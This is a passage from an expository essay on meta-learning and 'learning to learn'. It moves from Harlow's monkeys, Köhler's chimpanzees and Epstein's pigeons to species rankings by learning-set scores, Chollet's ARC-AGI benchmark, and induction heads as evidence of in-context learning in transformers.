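The proof that training leads to the optimal algorithm assumes that the network can represent that algorithm and that training finds it. Both assumptions are plausible for 20-step episodes, but the networks that fell behind the Gittins index over 500 pulls show that training can miss the optimal algorithm. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) extends the theory to transformers, which have also reached Bayes-optimal prediction in experiments of this kind.

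### Outside the training family

An optimal algorithm is optimal only for the prior it was built on. Wang and colleagues trained networks on several families of two-armed bandits and tested each network on the other families as well. Networks trained on arms whose payoff rates add up to 1 did better on such bandits than networks trained on unrelated arms, but worse on bandits with unrelated arms.

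Suppose the left arm pays 60% of the time and the right arm 90%. A network that assumes the rates add up to 1 will infer from frequent wins on the left that the right arm pays only 40%. Unless an unlucky start drives it to the right, it will stay on the left and earn about 30 points less over 100 pulls than it would have on the right.

Training does sometimes transfer to different tasks. Networks trained on easy bandits, with payoff rates of 10% and 90%, did well on hard ones with rates of 40% and 60%. Training on the hard bandits transferred poorly to the easy ones. Ortega and colleagues knew of no adequate way to describe the structure of a family of tasks, so nobody could predict which families would transfer to which.

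*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) identifies a related weakness. Bayes-optimal agents are neutral about ambiguity, meaning they act in an unfamiliar situation as if they knew exactly how uncertain it was. People often become more cautious when they realize they lack knowledge. The paper's modified training methods made agents sensitive to both risk and ambiguity, at least in simple decision problems.

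Meta-learning can also happen unintentionally. Ortega and colleagues showed that a system with limited memory that learns from one long stream of data must eventually return to some earlier state. The stretches of data between these returns act like separate tasks, so ordinary training on the stream can amount to meta-learning. Developers don't control which learning algorithm this produces. This matters for language models, whose developers train them on text rather than on designed families of tasks.

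### Learned rules and language agents

One way around the limits of a family of training tasks is to make it much wider. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, traces this work from methods such as RL² to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. In 2023, DeepMind trained that agent on an enormous range of computer-generated tasks in a simulated 3D world, and it adapted to new tasks there about as quickly as people did.

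Other researchers have returned to Bengio's idea of learning the rule that changes the weights. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that they had discovered a reinforcement learning rule by meta-learning from the experience of many agents in many environments. On Atari video games, a standard benchmark, it beat the rules that people had designed, and it also did well on benchmarks not used in its discovery. Such a rule may work on a wider range of tasks than the inner algorithm of a recurrent network because it leaves the details of each new task to be learned.

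Researchers have also begun to meta-train agents built on language models. In late 2025, Yulun Jiang and colleagues adapted the central idea of RL² in a method called LaMer, which rewards a model for its results over several attempts at the same task and lets it reflect between attempts. Ordinary training rewards each attempt separately, so a model gains little by using one attempt to gather information. Models trained with LaMer explored more and adapted better to unfamiliar tasks, without further changes to their weights.

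## Whether sudden insight is the product of earlier learning

The networks that mastered Harlow's task could solve a new problem after one trial, but only because they had already trained on about three million episodes. Anyone who tested only a finished network would see it learn quickly and could overlook that earlier training. Harlow thought some psychologists had made this mistake about apes. He was replying to the Gestalt school, a group of German psychologists who explained perception and thought in terms of organized wholes instead of separate connections between stimulus and response. They held that an animal can grasp the solution to a problem all at once, which they called insight.

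### Köhler's chimpanzees

The main evidence for insight came from Wolfgang Köhler, who studied chimpanzees at a research station on Tenerife from 1913 to 1917. In all his experiments, as he explains in *The Mentality of Apes* (1925), he blocked the direct way to some food, left a roundabout way open, and let the animal see the whole situation.

In an early test, Köhler hung a basket of fruit two meters above the ground. Its string ran through a ring in the wire roof and ended in a loop over a tree branch three meters away. A chimpanzee named Sultan, who had not seen the preparations, drummed his feet against a wall and tried to attract the other apes. Then he suddenly made for the tree, climbed to the loop and pulled the string while watching the basket. A banana fell out, and a harder pull broke the string and brought down the rest. Köhler concluded that Sultan had understood how the string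 was connected to the basket. But Sultan never tried the best solution, slipping the loop off the branch, and Köhler decided that the test was too complicated to be very informative.

Köhler's best-known test used a banana and a wooden crate. As Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984) retell it in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, he put the banana out of reach in a corner of a room, with the crate about 2.5 meters from the spot below the banana. All six chimpanzees in the room jumped for the banana and failed. One of them then paced for several minutes, suddenly moved the crate to within half a meter of the spot, leapt up and tore the banana down.

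Köhler contrasted such solutions with those of Thorndike's cats. Thorndike shut a cat in a cage whose door opened when the cat pulled a loop of string. The cat bit and clawed at everything until it caught the loop by chance, and over many trials it escaped faster. *Pigeons, portals, and Pacman* (Rodrigues, Kirkman and colleagues, 2026) describes Köhler's objection that a cat can't easily see how the loop opens the door, so it can only find the answer by chance. He expected an animal that could see how the parts of a situation fit together to behave differently. His criterion of insight, which Shupe (2024) quotes in *The irreconcilability of insight*, was that the animal produces a complete solution that takes account of the whole situation.

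Yerkes agreed with him. When a chimpanzee named Chim suddenly succeeded at stacking boxes, Yerkes compared this to an orangutan's solution of a choice problem, which had come seemingly overnight after many days without progress. He called insight the only reasonable explanation of such sudden changes. He later listed the ability to repeat a solution readily as one of the signs of insight. Some of Köhler's animals did not meet that test. Köhler thought the young male Koko was as gifted as Sultan, but noted that Koko would get indignant because he could not remember how he had solved a similar test the day before.

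### Harlow's reply

In his 1944 paper, which Thomas quotes, Harlow wrote that in Gestalt terminology his experienced monkeys were solving new discriminations "insightfully". By 1949 he had recorded how monkeys reached that point, as their trial-2 scores rose from near chance to over 90%. An observer who arrived at problem 300 might see one wrong choice followed by an unbroken run of correct ones, and credit the monkey with insight. Harlow and his wife, the psychologist Margaret Kuenne Harlow, argued in *Scientific American* that year that trial and error and insight are two phases of one long process.

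Harlow's monkeys show that slow learning can end in sudden solutions, but they are weaker evidence about Köhler's chimpanzees, because the two men measured different things. Harlow's monkeys excelled on trial 2, after they had seen one outcome. A chimpanzee that uses a crate correctly on its first attempt has done the equivalent of choosing correctly on trial 1, when even Harlow's best monkeys could only guess.

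Maier and Schneirla (1964) complained in *Principles of Animal Psychology* that Köhler's methods permit insight to have an influence, while Harlow's exclude it. The criticism is fair, since the food in the learning-set task was hidden and nothing about the two objects revealed where it was. Köhler could have objected to the task for the same reason he objected to Thorndike's cages.

Harlow extended his claim to concepts. *Harlow, Harry* (Thomas, 2012) quotes him as writing in 1959 that all concepts, including redness, triangularity and number, "evolve only from" learning sets. Harlow thought that insight acquired through learning sets also appeared in oddity problems. Thomas's rats formed a learning set for odors on oddity problems without learning the concept of oddity, which shows that forming such a learning set is not enough to produce the concept. This is consistent with Harlow's claim,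 since he did not say that every learning set yields a concept, but his theory needs an account of what else is required.

### Sticks and boxes in play

The Gestalt case for insight also depended on what the chimpanzees had done before. Most of Köhler's chimpanzees were four to seven years old when he tested them, and little was known about their earlier experience with boxes, as Cook and Fowler (2013) point out in *"Insight" in pigeons*.

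In 1945 the American psychologist Herbert Birch reported a test on six young chimpanzees raised in captivity. He put food out of reach beyond the bars and placed a hoe so that pulling it straight back would bring the food in. Only two of the six got the food within half an hour. One already used sticks regularly, and the other solved the problem after accidentally brushing against the hoe. Birch then left sticks in the animals' enclosure for three days, and they used them to poke and pry at things without any food reward. When he repeated the test, all six solved it within 20 seconds.

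The change is large, but Birch had no comparison group that waited three days without sticks, so part of the gain may have come from meeting the same problem again. Still, that alone seems unlikely to explain why four animals that had made no progress in half an hour all succeeded so fast.

Paul Schiller, whose paper appeared in 1952 after his death, suspected that chimpanzees bring more to these problems than learned skills. In Köhler's most famous experiment, Sultan joined two sticks to make a longer one and raked in food with it. When Schiller gave such sticks to 48 chimpanzees with no food in sight, about two-thirds fitted them together in play. Some of his animals also stacked boxes, climbed up and jumped with their arms stretched toward an empty ceiling. So a chimpanzee might perform each part of a famous solution without a problem to solve. Schiller also found that general experience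 did not enable chimpanzees to solve such problems, and that they needed more specific practice.

Textbooks were slow to take account of these results. About sixty years after Köhler's report, Windholz and Lamal complained in *Köhler's insight revisited* that psychology textbooks still presented the two-stick experiment as the perfect example of insight and gave students the impression that the idea was thoroughly confirmed.

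Neither Birch nor Schiller explained how an animal combines familiar actions into a solution, such as how a chimpanzee that stacks boxes in play comes to stack them under a banana to reach it.

### Pigeons taught the parts of a solution

To study whether sudden insight comes from earlier learning, an experimenter needs an animal whose relevant experience is completely known. Epstein and colleagues chose pigeons, which do not normally push objects toward targets or climb on one object to reach another.

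They trained the birds in three ways:

- A bird learned to push a small cardboard box toward a green spot, which the experimenters moved from place to place. They stopped rewarding pushes when the spot was absent, so that the bird would not push aimlessly.
- The same bird learned to climb onto a box fixed to the floor and peck a toy banana hanging above it.
- It spent time alone with the banana out of reach until it no longer jumped or flew at it.

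The banana was never present while the birds learned to push the box. For the test, the experimenters hung it 41 centimeters from the floor, placed the box elsewhere and removed the spot. The first three birds stretched toward the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then each rather suddenly began to push the box toward the banana, stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked. All three finished in under two minutes. A fourth bird failed for 20 minutes under bright filming lights but succeeded within four minutes after the experimenters dimmed them.

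Seven other pigeons had incomplete or altered training:

| Training | Birds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pecked the banana but never learned to climb | 2 | Neither reached the banana, even with the box directly beneath it |
| Climbed and pecked but never learned to push | 2 | Neither pushed the box |
| Climbed, pecked and pushed, but without a target | 2 | Both pushed aimlessly, and one reached the banana after more than 14 minutes |
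| Full training, but still inclined to jump and fly | 1 | Flew at the banana for several minutes, then solved the problem after about seven |

The groups are very small, but the differences between them are clear and agree with a later replication by Luciano, which Rodrigues and colleagues summarize. Luciano trained two pigeons to push a box away from the spot. In the test, one pushed the box away from the banana and the other did not push at all.

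According to Epstein and colleagues, the birds seemed confused at first because two habits competed, one directed at the banana and one at the box. The banana habit faded quickly because the birds had learned that jumping and flying were useless. They then pushed the box, and once it was under the banana, they faced the scene in which they had learned to climb and peck. The experimenters called this last step automatic chaining, because each action creates the cue for the next.

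Epstein (1987), in *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, extended this work with a pigeon that had also learned to open a door. When he placed the box behind the door and the banana out of reach, the pigeon quickly combined all four skills.

The pigeons met Köhler's standards of suddenness, directness and continuity. Either pigeons have insight in his sense, or his standards can't distinguish insight from a combination of trained habits.

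### Do the pigeons understand the box?

To decide between these possibilities, Cook and Fowler first repeated the single-box test with two pigeons. One pushed the box all over the arena for 20 minutes without climbing on it. It had never learned that pushing without a target brought no food. After six sessions of revised training, it solved the problem in 128 seconds, and every push brought the box closer to the banana. The other bird, which received similarly revised training before its first test, took 166 seconds.

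They then offered two boxes at once. Both were blue, and the pigeons had practiced pushing each, but one had a flat top while the other had a funnel and metal prongs that kept a bird from standing on it. A pigeon that understood what the box was for should have pushed only the flat one. One bird moved both around the arena with no clear preference. Another reached the banana in all three of its two-box tests, but it took a wandering route, and in the second test it moved the useless box farther than the useful one. It needed only 24 seconds to reach the banana when given the flat box alone. It could tell the boxes apart, since it later learned within one session to push only the one with prongs.

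Cook and Fowler concluded that the birds did not understand the box as a means to an end. The test involved only two pigeons and was demanding, because neither bird had been trained to stand on the blue boxes. But the contrast with the direct routes in the single-box tests makes chained habits the better explanation.

Rodrigues and colleagues studied the question in pigeons using a touchscreen. The birds pecked to steer a Pac-Man figure around barriers to a picture of a banana, and separately learned to send it through portals to reach a green dot. Only three of the eight birds completed the training. In the first test, a barrier completely blocked the way to the banana, and all three used a portal to reach it on their first attempt. They began pecking in less than a second, without the pause that had impressed Köhler. In a later puzzle, the portals led away from the banana. Two birds ignored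 them on the first attempt, then got stuck going back and forth through them on the second. The researchers regard the results as evidence of insight. The errors on the second attempt suggest that the portals and the banana each triggered a trained habit, and that either habit could control the birds' behavior.

### Crows, rooks and orangutans

Other psychologists have defended insight with problems that are harder to break down into trained parts. Shupe reports that most of them now use the British zoologist William Thorpe's 1956 definition of insight as the sudden production of a useful new response without trial and error. In one popular test, string-pulling, a bird perches above food hanging on a long string and has to pull up a loop, stand on it and repeat until it can reach the food. Ravens, keas and New Caledonian crows can do this.

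A simpler explanation is that each pull brings the food closer, which rewards the bird for pulling again. In *Science News*, Susan Milius reports that Russell Gray and his colleagues gave a New Caledonian crow named Zola several variations on the task that wouldn't confuse a person, and the crow's smooth performance broke down. Gray concluded that the original performance did not show full, humanlike insight.

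Orangutans are a harder case. In 2007 Natacha Mendes, Daniel Hanus and Josep Call gave five of them a peanut floating out of reach in a transparent tube. On the first trial, all five fetched mouthfuls of water from a drinker and spat them into the tube until they could reach the peanut. Here too, every mouthful brings the food closer, but a 2022 study found that orangutans could solve the task without seeing this, which counts against visual feedback as the explanation. Shupe considers experiments of this type among the best evidence for insight in Thorpe's sense, because both the problem and the use of water were new.

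Some of the other evidence is weaker. Rooks have raised a floating worm by dropping stones into the water, but they had learned to drop stones for food in earlier experiments. *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* (2024) cites primates and large-brained birds that bent wire into hooks and rarely failed after their first success, which researchers have interpreted as sudden insight. But rare failures after a first success show only that an animal learns quickly from an outcome, as Harlow's experienced monkeys did.

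The dispute is partly about what "insight" means. Shupe notes that psychologists usually identify insight in people by the feeling of a sudden solution, which animals can't report. In animals, they identify it by ruling out learned associations, although some theorists think associations produce human insight too. *Current Understanding of the "Insight" Phenomenon Across Disciplines* (2021) adds that insight is a property of solutions rather than problems, because any problem designed for insight can also be solved in another way. If so, an animal's success on a task can't by itself show whether it used insight.

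### Joining skills learned apart

Harlow's argument that insight comes from earlier learning is strong for new problems of a familiar kind. Epstein's pigeons solved a problem of a new kind without practicing on a long series of similar problems, so they can't have done it by forming a learning set. Their earlier learning supplied the parts of the solution, but something else combined them.

Psychologists had argued about that step since the 1930s. Maier, who had studied how rats combine separate experiences, thought the present situation and the animal's motivation set up a "field of strain" that integrates those experiences. Hull replied that this only restated in new terms that the animal had solved the problem. He believed ordinary principles of learning could explain the solution. Epstein (1985) quotes Hull's reply in *Interconnection of Three Repertoires*.

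Epstein's account comes close to what Hull wanted, but Hull's complaint still applies to one part of it. Epstein and colleagues said they did not know why the birds pushed the box toward the banana, which looks nothing like a green spot. They suggested that the birds treated the two alike because both had become important through food, and called this functional generalization. By itself, the term only names what happened. But they also found that pigeons trained to push toward the spot, but not to peck the banana, did not push toward the banana until they had learned to peck it, which supports the idea that the banana's history with food mattered.

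The pigeon experiments show only that learning could have produced the solutions found by Köhler's chimpanzees and by orangutans whose early lives nobody recorded. Experimenters could find out more by adapting Harlow's method. They could teach animals many pairs of separate skills and test each pair once, on a problem that requires both. If the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from pair to pair, the animals would be learning to combine skills, and Harlow's account would extend to a new kind of problem. If the share started well above zero and stayed level, the ability to combine skills would have to come from something other than practice at combining them.

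## Whether speed of learning to learn ranks species or machines

Harlow's procedure let psychologists compare the minds of different species by giving almost any animal hundreds of two-choice problems and recording its trial-2 score. Bateson had only guessed which animals reach which level of learning, but a learning-set curve was a measurement. Herman (2010), in *What Laboratory Research has Told Us about Dolphin Cognition*, recalls that comparing learning-set curves was the most popular way of ranking species by intelligence from the 1950s to the early 1970s.

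### One procedure and one number

In 1965 the psychologist J. M. Warren plotted the trial-2 scores of six species against the number of problems each had solved. According to Thomas, the rhesus monkey did best, with 85% after 400 problems, while the rat and the squirrel tied for last with 60% after 1,800. Squirrel monkeys, marmosets and cats came in between. By Levine's formula, the rhesus monkey was following the right rule on 70% of its problems and the rat on 20%.

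In 1970 William Hodos extended the comparison to 16 species, and his subjects included two children. One child, with an IQ of 136, scored 100% after 100 problems, while the tree shrew was still performing at chance after 1,000.

These graphs appealed to people partly because the order looked right, with a child at the top, rhesus monkeys above cats, and rodents near the bottom. The order also seemed to agree with brain measurements. In 1977 Riddell and Corl compared the slopes of the learning-set curves of 13 species with three indices of brain development. According to Thomas, the rank correlations were 0.87, 0.95 and 0.98, where 1 means two orderings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The highest was for an index that estimates how many neurons a species has beyond those it needs to stay alive.

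Even correlations this high can't show why the orderings agree. If the problems favor animals with good eyesight, and those animals also tend to score high on the brain indices, the two orderings will match whether or not the high scorers learn better. A single corrected score can also change the correlation considerably. If each of 13 species has the same rank on both lists, and a better test then moves one of them from second-to-last to third on the learning list, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.75.

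### Rats that could smell the answer

By 1977 Warren had abandoned the idea of ranking species by how quickly they learn to learn. In 1974 he pointed out that primates see color, depth and detail better than most other mammals. He concluded that there was "no basis for guessing" how far other animals' poor scores on visual problems reflected poor learning rather than poor vision.

He cited an experiment published that year by Burton Slotnick and Howard Katz, who gave rats a series of problems with floral scents. The rats learned to solve new problems with one error or none, and Slotnick and Katz suggested that the rats were following "win-stay, lose-shift". They did not report trial-2 scores, so nobody could place their rats on Hodos's graph. But Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, judges that the rats improved much faster with odors than rats had with visual problems, and rivaled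 monkeys.

A skeptic could still say that the rats had only lost bad habits, which is roughly what Harlow's error-factor theory claims for monkeys. Reid and Morris made a similar objection in 1992. Slotnick, Hanford and Hodos (2000), in *Can Rats Acquire an Olfactory Learning Set?*, answered it with a control group. One group of rats learned many two-odor problems, while the other kept repeating the first problem well after they were near perfect on it. When the experimenters introduced new odors, the controls began at chance, but the first group made almost no errors. Both groups had had enough time to lose bad habits, so the difference came from the variety of problems. Hodos's own earlier graph had put the rat near the bottom.

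*An Investigation of Oddity Concept Learning by Rats* (Bailey and Thomas, 1998) reports the trial-2 scores that Slotnick and Katz left out. The experiment used scented ping-pong balls, and the odd scent was always correct. There were four rats, though Thomas's later encyclopedia entry mentions three. As a group, they chose correctly on trial 2 in 60% of the first 15 problems, 87% of the next 15, and 82% and 75% of the two sets of 15 after that. They averaged 81% over the last 45 problems, close to the 85% that Warren's rhesus monkeys needed 400 problems to reach.

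The comparison favors the rats because they had more practice on each problem than the monkeys did. Each of the rats' problems lasted between 40 and 100 trials, not counting repeats after errors, so a rat had made between 1,200 and 3,000 choices by the end of problem 30. A monkey makes 2,400 choices in 400 problems of the usual six trials. The rats therefore needed far fewer problems than the monkeys but about as many choices. Hodos's horizontal axis showed only the number of problems. Bailey and Thomas also suspected that an odd smell among identical ones is especially noticeable, which would make the rats' task easier than telling a thimble from a bottle cap.

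The rats averaged 45% on trial 1, but Rat 2 seems to have used the concept of oddity for a while. He chose the odd ball on trial 1 in nine of ten problems early on and in ten of eleven from problem 16 to 26, then fell back to chance. Bailey noticed that Rat 2 was the only rat that examined all three balls before choosing at the start.

The design may have discouraged him. On problems 12 to 15, the wrong scent had been the correct, odd one in an earlier problem, and all four rats chose it on trial 1 each time. They had apparently remembered scents from 8 to 49 days earlier. The rats also had little reason to look for a concept, since a wrong first choice delayed their food by less than a minute. Thomas and Noble (1988) had earlier found the same split with 300 five-trial odor problems, in which two of three rats beat chance on trial 2 and none did on trial 1. An animal can evidently form a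 learning set quickly and still fail at a task that should count in a ranking by intelligence.

### Dolphins, lorises and pigeons

Rats are the best-known case, but other species have also moved up when experimenters changed the method. Herman's first learning-set studies, with the dolphins Wela, Kea and Nana, found no reliable improvement from one block of problems to the next. He then improved the method and tested Kea again on pairs of sounds. In her last block she chose correctly on trial 2 about 93% of the time, as well as the best primates. She was the same dolphin with the same brain, and a graph drawn from the first study would have put her beside the tree shrew. (She also had unusual ears. Dolphins in Herman's laboratory could detect a difference in pitch of 0.1% to 0.2%, while the one he tested for color vision had none.)

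Reviewers had described slow lorises and galagos, small nocturnal relatives of monkeys, as virtually untrainable on visual problems. Ehrlich and Musicant retested them and found that they did benefit from practice on sets of similar problems.

A detail of the display can greatly affect how fast pigeons learn. In experiments that Zentall describes, they had to peck the odd color among three keys. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and the birds reached about 50% by favoring one color, then made little further progress. With one odd key among five they learned rapidly, although guessing would now be right only 20% of the time. With one among 25 they learned faster still. The odd key probably stood out better against a larger background of identical ones, as it does for people. Tests with only three keys would have suggested that pigeons can hardly learn the task.

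### The objection to a single scale

These experiments show that the graphs ranked some animals wrongly. Hodos himself, with C. B. G. Campbell, had argued in 1969 that living animals don't form a single scale from lower to higher, and accused comparative psychologists of assuming that they do. M. E. Bitterman, for example, had written in 1965 of how learning changes "as we ascend the phyletic scale". Hodos and Campbell traced this idea to the *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature, which goes back to Aristotle. Evolution is a branching tree, and rats, cats and rhesus monkeys are all living species, none descended from another, so arranging them by trial-2 score can't show how the ability to learn evolved.

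The psychologist Gary Greenberg later defended a modified scale against them. He argued that evolution does produce improvement, that complexity is the sign of it, and that animals can be sorted into levels of organization, an idea he took from T. C. Schneirla. This may be a useful way to classify animals, but it needs an independent measure of complexity. Learning-set scores are a poor measure because they can rise 20 or 30 points when the experimenter switches from objects to smells.

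Psychologists had also been selective about which rankings to believe. Thomas (1986), in *Vertebrate Intelligence*, describes a 1954 study in which Harold Fink taught the same maze to college students, pigs, dogs, cats, chickens, rats, a goat, a rabbit, and turtles and tortoises. To make the comparison fair, Fink based each kind of animal's time limit on its running speed, so turtles got 30 minutes a trial and dogs little more than one. But a turtle that takes half an hour to reach its food has a harder time connecting the food with the route. In the final ranking, students came first and the painted turtles beat the rats, the rabbit and the cats. Few people would conclude that a turtle is more intelligent than a cat. Learning is confounded with senses, motivation and speed in both Fink's ranking and the learning-set graphs, but the graphs were easier to believe because they confirmed what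 people already thought.

Bitterman looked for differences in kind rather than in speed. He gave animals a series of reversals and tested only whether they learned later ones faster. In his early data, mammals and birds improved whether the cue was a place or a picture, turtles improved only with places, and fish did not improve at all. By 1975, fish and reptiles had shown some improvement on both types of problem, so the groups no longer fell into a clear order.

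In 1987 Euan Macphail suggested that all the apparent differences in intellect among vertebrates other than humans might come from perception, movement and motivation. This hypothesis is hard to test because almost any failure can be blamed on an unsuitable test. Zentall admits that experimenters can't know when they have found the ideal conditions for a species, and he sensibly treats the hypothesis as a challenge to keep looking. Still, if a species fails across many well-chosen tasks, that is some evidence of a limit, though never as clear as the evidence from a success.

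### Thomas's hierarchy

Thomas (1980), in *Evolution of Intelligence*, built on that asymmetry. He proposed ignoring how fast an animal learns and asking only which tasks it can learn at all under conditions that suit it. He took the lower levels of his hierarchy from Robert Gagné's list of types of human learning and the upper levels from formal logic, because logic can define a task without words.

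| Level | What the animal learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Habituation | Ignoring a harmless noise that keeps recurring |
| 2 | Signal learning | Salivating at a buzzer |
| 3 | Stimulus-response learning | Lifting a leg for food |
| 4 | Chaining | Performing several such responses in a row |
| 5 | Concurrent discrimination | Keeping several object problems in mind at once |
| 6 | Class concepts | Picking the odd one among objects never seen before |
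| 7 | Concepts joined by "and", "or" or "if" | Picking the odd object if the tray is white |
| 8 | Concepts joined by "if and only if" | Picking a straight-edged shape for a matching pair and only for a matching pair |

Fish, reptiles, birds and mammals had all reached level 5. Monkeys and apes had reached level 7, and nobody had yet tested animals at level 8. Thomas puzzled for decades over where learning sets belonged, and finally put them alongside level 5 because they involve many discriminations learned one after another instead of together. Learning sets were supposed to separate monkeys from rats, but this puts them beside a level that every class of vertebrate tested has reached. Thomas expected the real differences among birds and mammals to appear at levels 6 to 8.

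The rats with ping-pong balls did not reach level 6, but Rat 2's two runs of successes suggest that they might with a better procedure.

The hierarchy also has weaknesses. Its order is mostly logical, since each upper level is defined in terms of the ones below, and an animal's brain need not follow that order. The supporting data on difficulty came from counting the trials people needed to learn each type of concept, which is also a measure of speed, though a safer one because all the learners belonged to one species. Thomas's method also discards information. In his laboratory, squirrel monkeys took about 400 trials to master problems with three misleading cues, and college students took about 34. He refused to conclude from this that students are smarter than squirrel monkeys. The figures alone don't prove that they are, but a twelvefold gap still needs an explanation, and a difference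 in eyesight is not an obvious one, since both groups could do the task.

Speed is still informative when the learners share the same senses and materials. Harlow's laboratory could fairly compare infant monkeys with adults, and Slotnick's could compare rats trained on many odors with rats trained on two. Differences in what learners transfer between tasks are also harder to explain by eyesight than differences in speed. Warren still thought in 1974 that primates were unusual in applying a rule from one type of task to another and in suppressing it where it did not apply.

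### Chollet's measure for machines

The recurrent networks that mastered Harlow's task needed about three million episodes of training, so they would probably have been next to the tree shrew at problem 1,000 on Hodos's graph. Whether such a network is a very good learner or a very poor one depends on whether its training is counted.

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that comparisons of intelligence must take learning efficiency into account. With enough data or hand-written knowledge, a developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task, so we can learn little about a system from its skill alone. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system gains new skills over a range of tasks, given its initial knowledge (its priors), how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ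 from the old.

The animal graphs recorded only the problems an animal met in the experiment. They left out what a rhesus monkey brings to the laboratory, including eyes suited to telling small objects apart. Chollet's definition is more careful because it controls for such advantages. He also thought comparisons make sense only between systems with similar priors and a shared range of tasks, and he chose the human range.

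His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later called ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles on colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their correct outputs, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle and are meant to require only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. Chollet published 800 puzzles and kept 200 secret.

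Machines did badly on the first version of ARC-AGI for five years. Then, in December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on unpublished puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation. When a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025, the leading models scored in the low single digits. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on it. The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, and it scores players on how many actions they need compared with people. The leading models scored below 1% at its launch, but results on the first two versions suggest that scores will rise.

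Warren's objection applies to at least the early failures. People see an ARC puzzle as a picture, whereas language models usually received it as rows of digits. In 2023 Yudong Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 fifty of the easiest puzzles in this form, and it solved 13. When they used a separate program to turn each grid into a list of objects, it solved nearly twice as many. This resembles switching rats from visual problems to odors, except that odors didn't make the rats' problem logically easier, since the rat still had to discover which of two things was rewarded. Listing the objects in a grid solves part of the puzzle, because seeing which squares belong together is often half of it. GPT-4's failures therefore came partly from a real gap in ability and partly from the format. Later models did well on grids written as text, so the format no longer explains much about performance on the first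 two versions of ARC.

A high score can also overstate a machine's ability if the machine has had a lot of relevant practice. OpenAI had trained the version of o3 that took the test on about three-quarters of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, and Harlow's monkeys became good at new pairs of objects in the same way. A high score on unpublished puzzles shows that a system can solve new problems of a familiar kind, but Chollet's definition also takes into account how much practice that took. Comparisons depend on the unit of measurement too. The rats looked quicker or equal depending on whether one counted problems or choices, and o3 gained almost 12 points by using more computation on the same examples. Counting actions in a game makes the comparison look cleaner but leaves out earlier experience. A person who has never seen the game has still spent years handling objects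 and pursuing goals, and a model has been trained on more text than anyone could read. Nobody has found a common unit for these two kinds of experience, so Chollet's ratio is much better for comparing two models trained in similar ways than for comparing a model with a person.

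## Evidence that transformers run a learning algorithm on their prompt

The recurrent networks that mastered Harlow's task were trained on problems designed to teach them how to learn, whereas language models are pretrained only to predict text. Whether pretraining still gives them a learning algorithm depends on what they compute as they process a prompt.

### Few-shot prompts

In-context learning became widely known in 2020 through GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested it with three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction, a one-shot prompt added one worked example, and a few-shot prompt added as many as would fit, usually 10 to 100. Over 42 benchmarks, the average zero-shot score rose steadily with the size of the model, but the few-shot score rose faster, so larger models gained more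 from examples.

Examples in the prompt can raise a model's score without teaching it anything new, for instance by showing the expected answer format. That explanation fits the team's tests with novel words less well. The model read the definition of an invented word once and then had to use the word in a sentence. Pretraining can't have supplied the meaning, so the model must have taken it from the prompt. But the task may have required little more than copying, since fitting a new noun into a suitable sentence takes the same skill as fitting in a familiar one.

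### Induction heads

Researchers have traced one kind of copying in detail. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer can use what the layers below it have computed. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. In most transformers, a small feedforward network then processes the result at each position.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a circuit of two heads in different layers that completes repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. (Real models split a name like this into several tokens, but the principle is the same.) The circuit then works in three steps:

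1. In the lower layer, a head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies information about the token there. The position of "Dursley" now also records that "Mrs" came before it.
2. In the higher layer, the induction head at the second "Mrs" has a query that fits the keys of positions preceded by "Mrs". It therefore attends to "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies the token it has found, which makes "Dursley" more likely as the next token.

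Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token in the prompt and predict the token that followed it. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier, for example, they predict "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". The rule doesn't depend on these particular words, so it works on new material, as "win-stay, lose-shift" does. Induction heads even complete repeated sequences of random tokens.

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training the advantage was below 0.15 nats (units of natural log probability), meaning that the models typically gave the correct token less than 1.2 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The advantage then jumped to about 0.4 nats, or about 1.5 times as much probability, while the models were reading their 2.5 billionth to 5 billionth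 tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period, which for the large models was only 1% or 2% of the way through training.

The models' predictions also changed on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. They became better at finishing "the Dursleys" after it had appeared before, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

To test whether one change caused the other, the team also intervened on the models. One-layer models never made the jump, as expected if the circuit needs two layers. The team then altered the architecture so that each key could include information about the previous token, which the lower head normally supplies. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier. Finally, the team removed induction heads from small trained models that had attention but no feedforward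 networks, and almost all their in-context learning disappeared.

The evidence is much weaker for large models, in which the team did not remove any heads. For some of these, they had only 15 snapshots from all of training, so the two changes could easily seem closer in time than they were. The jump might also mark the point at which a model first learns to combine its layers, which would make other mechanisms possible.

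A later, more tightly controlled experiment in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) gave small transformers two labeled examples and a query that matched one of them. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for a while, then rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction circuits formed. The networks also handled new examples and new pairs of labels, so they had not memorized the training sequences.

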